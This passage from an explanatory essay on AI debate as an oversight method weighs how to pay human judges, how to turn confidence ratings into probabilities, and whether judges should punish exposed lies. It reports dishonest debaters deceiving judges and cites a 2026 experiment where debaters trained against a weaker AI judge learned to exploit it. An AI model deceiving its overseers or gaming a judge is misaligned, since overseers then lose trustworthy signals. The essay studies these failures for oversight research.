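None of these experiments varied how judges were rewarded. The detective-story study paid a fixed bonus for correct answers, and the experiments of Parrish and colleagues paid for correct answers and for abstaining. Neither scheme rewards judges for reporting an exact probability.

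### Why a confidence rating is not a probability

A judge who chooses the more likely of two answers must think it at least 50% likely. A rating scale that starts at zero therefore can't be a scale of probabilities for the chosen answer, unless judges ignore its lower half.

Suppose a judge chooses answer A and gives a rating of 40. Taken literally, this is a 40% probability for A, so the judge should have chosen B. But a judge who treats 0 as a pure guess and 100 as certainty would mean 70%. Under a Brier rule that pays up to $1, the judge earns more if A is wrong on the first reading, but more if A is right on the second.

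| Meaning of a rating of 40 | Payment if A is correct | Payment if A is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40% likely | $0.64 | $0.84 |
| 70% likely | $0.91 | $0.51 |

Under the literal reading, the judge earns more when the answer they chose is wrong.

Some judges in the COVID-19 experiment clearly did not use the confidence scale as a probability scale. Rahman and colleagues grouped first answers by confidence and reported how often the judges in each group later changed their minds. From those rates, we can work out that about 52% of the first answers rated 0 to 40 were correct. These judges were roughly guessing, as a low rating would suggest, but they were not wrong 60% to 100% of the time, which is what those ratings would mean on a probability scale.

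This makes the published Brier scores hard to interpret. Rahman and colleagues report an average squared error of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Always reporting 50% would give 0.25. Reporting 70% for every chosen answer after debate would give 0.21, which is better than the judges' ratings did, but some of their extra error may come from treating "not very confident" as "probably wrong".

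Ratings can still help a researcher decide which judgments to trust. In a combined sample from Carro and colleagues' debate and discussion groups, accuracy after the debate was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among the 27.6% of judges who gave a rating of at least 85. A researcher could use such results to convert ratings into probabilities afterwards, but a judge who doesn't know the conversion can't tell which rating will earn the most. It is simpler to ask for the probability of a named answer, with 50% marked as no preference.

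### Verdicts and probabilities

The original debate proposal needs only a verdict, for which a fixed bonus is enough, while a probability calls for a strictly proper rule.

Michael and colleagues prefer probabilities because they limit the damage from a confusing debate, but this works only if judges recognise when they are confused. If judges feel 95% sure after a misleading debate, asking for a probability makes little difference.

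Collecting verdicts from several judges doesn't recover their probabilities. If ten judges each believe answer A is 60% likely, all ten vote for A, and a trainer who uses the share of votes as the reward treats A as certain.

In prover–estimator debate, a more elaborate protocol that Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, one AI system breaks a claim into subclaims and another estimates the probability of each. The first system then challenges an estimate, and the process repeats until it reaches a question simple enough for a human to judge. An AI system therefore supplies most of the probabilities, and the human judges the last question.

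The protocol is meant to deal with obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. Its guarantee applies to stable arguments, in which small errors in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. A ten-point error could be harmless in one argument but change the conclusion of another, so stability doesn't give researchers a single error tolerance for setting judges' pay.

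Errors that judges share are more dangerous than errors that vary from judge to judge. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who found that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if the same arguments fool all three, the majority is right only 70%.

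In Carro and colleagues' data, majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after. Discussing the debate did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

The researchers calculated the votes afterwards from individual answers, so participants couldn't have adjusted their confidence to influence the result. If a trainer announced that confident votes would count for more, a judge who wanted their side to win would have a reason to claim 100% confidence. Scoring each judge's probability separately would penalize this, but a judge who cared enough about the verdict might still exaggerate.

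### Should judges punish exposed lies?

Irving and colleagues originally wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie, even if that debater's answer still seemed right, rather than simply report their own beliefs.

The argument for this rule is that it deters lying in future debates. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, and a debater caught lying always loses, a skilled debater will never lie. But punishing a lie may require the judge to vote against the answer they believe, and the rule deters lying only if judges do so.

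Michael and colleagues decided against the rule because their honest debaters sometimes misread the story and judges couldn't always tell whether someone had lied. They instead asked judges to report how likely each answer was to be the one marked correct. This also let them observe whether judges would develop their own norms.

Judges usually turned strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, without being told to, and this sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In some debates, the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied. In at least one, the honest debater lied deliberately because they thought it would help. In 8% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had been caught saying something false.

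The two approaches differ less than they appear to, because an exposed lie is also evidence about which answer is right. Suppose debaters defending the wrong answer get caught in a lie three times as often as debaters defending the right one. A judge who was at 50% before catching a debater in a lie should report a 25% probability that this debater's answer is right. If the trainer rewards each debater with the base-2 logarithm of the judge's probability for their answer, the caught debater gets −2 and the opponent gets −0.42. If the judge instead reported 1% to punish the lie, the rewards would be −6.64 and −0.01.

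As honest debaters improve, they should get caught in lies less often, so an exposed lie becomes stronger evidence of dishonesty. If dishonest debaters get caught 99 times as often as honest ones, an honest judge who started at 50% also reports a 1% chance that the debater caught lying is the honest one. This fits Michael and colleagues' expectation that punishing exposed lies will become more useful as debaters get stronger.

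A trainer still can't pay judges to report their beliefs and also expect them to punish a debater for a lie that hardly affects the answer. Suppose a judge believes the debater's answer is 80% likely despite the lie, but reports 5% as punishment. Under the 2023 scoring rule, this lowers the judge's expected score by 2.75, as much as the deduction for 55 extra rounds.

The trainer could instead ask the judge for the probability of each answer and, separately, whether either debater lied. The trainer would reward the judge for an honest probability and penalize a debater whose lie was confirmed. This would still deter lying without distorting the judge's probability, but someone would have to establish what counts as a lie. If mistakes incur the same penalty, debaters may learn to make vague claims that nobody can prove false.

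Michael and colleagues also consider a stricter fallback for confusing debates, under which judges favour a side only when it has proved its own case. The drawback is that judges could no longer treat a debater's failure to refute a claim as evidence for it. Short debates would rely on that inference to settle questions whose full proofs are too long for the judge to read.

### When an AI judge learns from human reports

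Recent debate training has used AI judges. Besides the work of Kenton and colleagues, there is a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Carro and colleagues describe. In that experiment, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Neither result shows how debaters would respond to rewards based on paid human reports.

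Telling an AI judge to act like a particular person does not ensure that it will reproduce that person's judgments. Rahman and colleagues gave an AI model the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and it agreed with the corresponding person in 66.1% of debates. The model was right in up to 78.5% of debates and the people in 70.1%, so at those rates they would have agreed about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. These AI judges may be useful because they are more accurate, but they are poor substitutes for the people they imitate.

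Michael and colleagues propose an AI judge. To build it, they would train human judges in calibration, give them continuous feedback, and keep collecting new judgments as the debaters improved. The AI judge could learn to predict the correct answers, the human judges' reported probabilities, or a mixture of the two.

A model that learns to predict human reports also learns how people shade them. Suppose judges believe 90% in a certain kind of debate but report 75%. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict 75%, because the average report minimises that error. Collecting more reports only makes the 75% estimate more precise. The model then repeats the judges' shading toward 50% in every debate it scores, which halves the gap between the debaters' logarithmic rewards, as it did for a single human judge.

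Training on correct answers can remove this distortion. If the favoured answer is right 90% of the time when judges report 75%, a model that learns from the answers will predict 90%. The correction is the same whether the judges were shading their reports or were sincerely underconfident. But the model can't separate judges who report exactly 50% for different reasons, unless something in the debate or in their other reports distinguishes them.

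An AI judge trained on correct answers may also learn to ignore the debate. If the model has learned the story in earlier training, it can answer without the arguments, and a debater gains nothing by arguing well. Michael and colleagues suggest that training on human judgments may help, because the human judges had to rely on the arguments, but doubt that it would solve the problem completely.

For questions without known answers, the trainer has to assume that a correction learned elsewhere still applies. It may not if judges shade their reports more in unfamiliar or technical debates, or if the trainer changes how judges are paid. A correction fitted to judges on an hourly wage could make their reports too extreme if they stopped shading under a new payment scheme. Before using the corrected probabilities as rewards, the trainer would need to collect new reports under that scheme and audit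 some of the claims.
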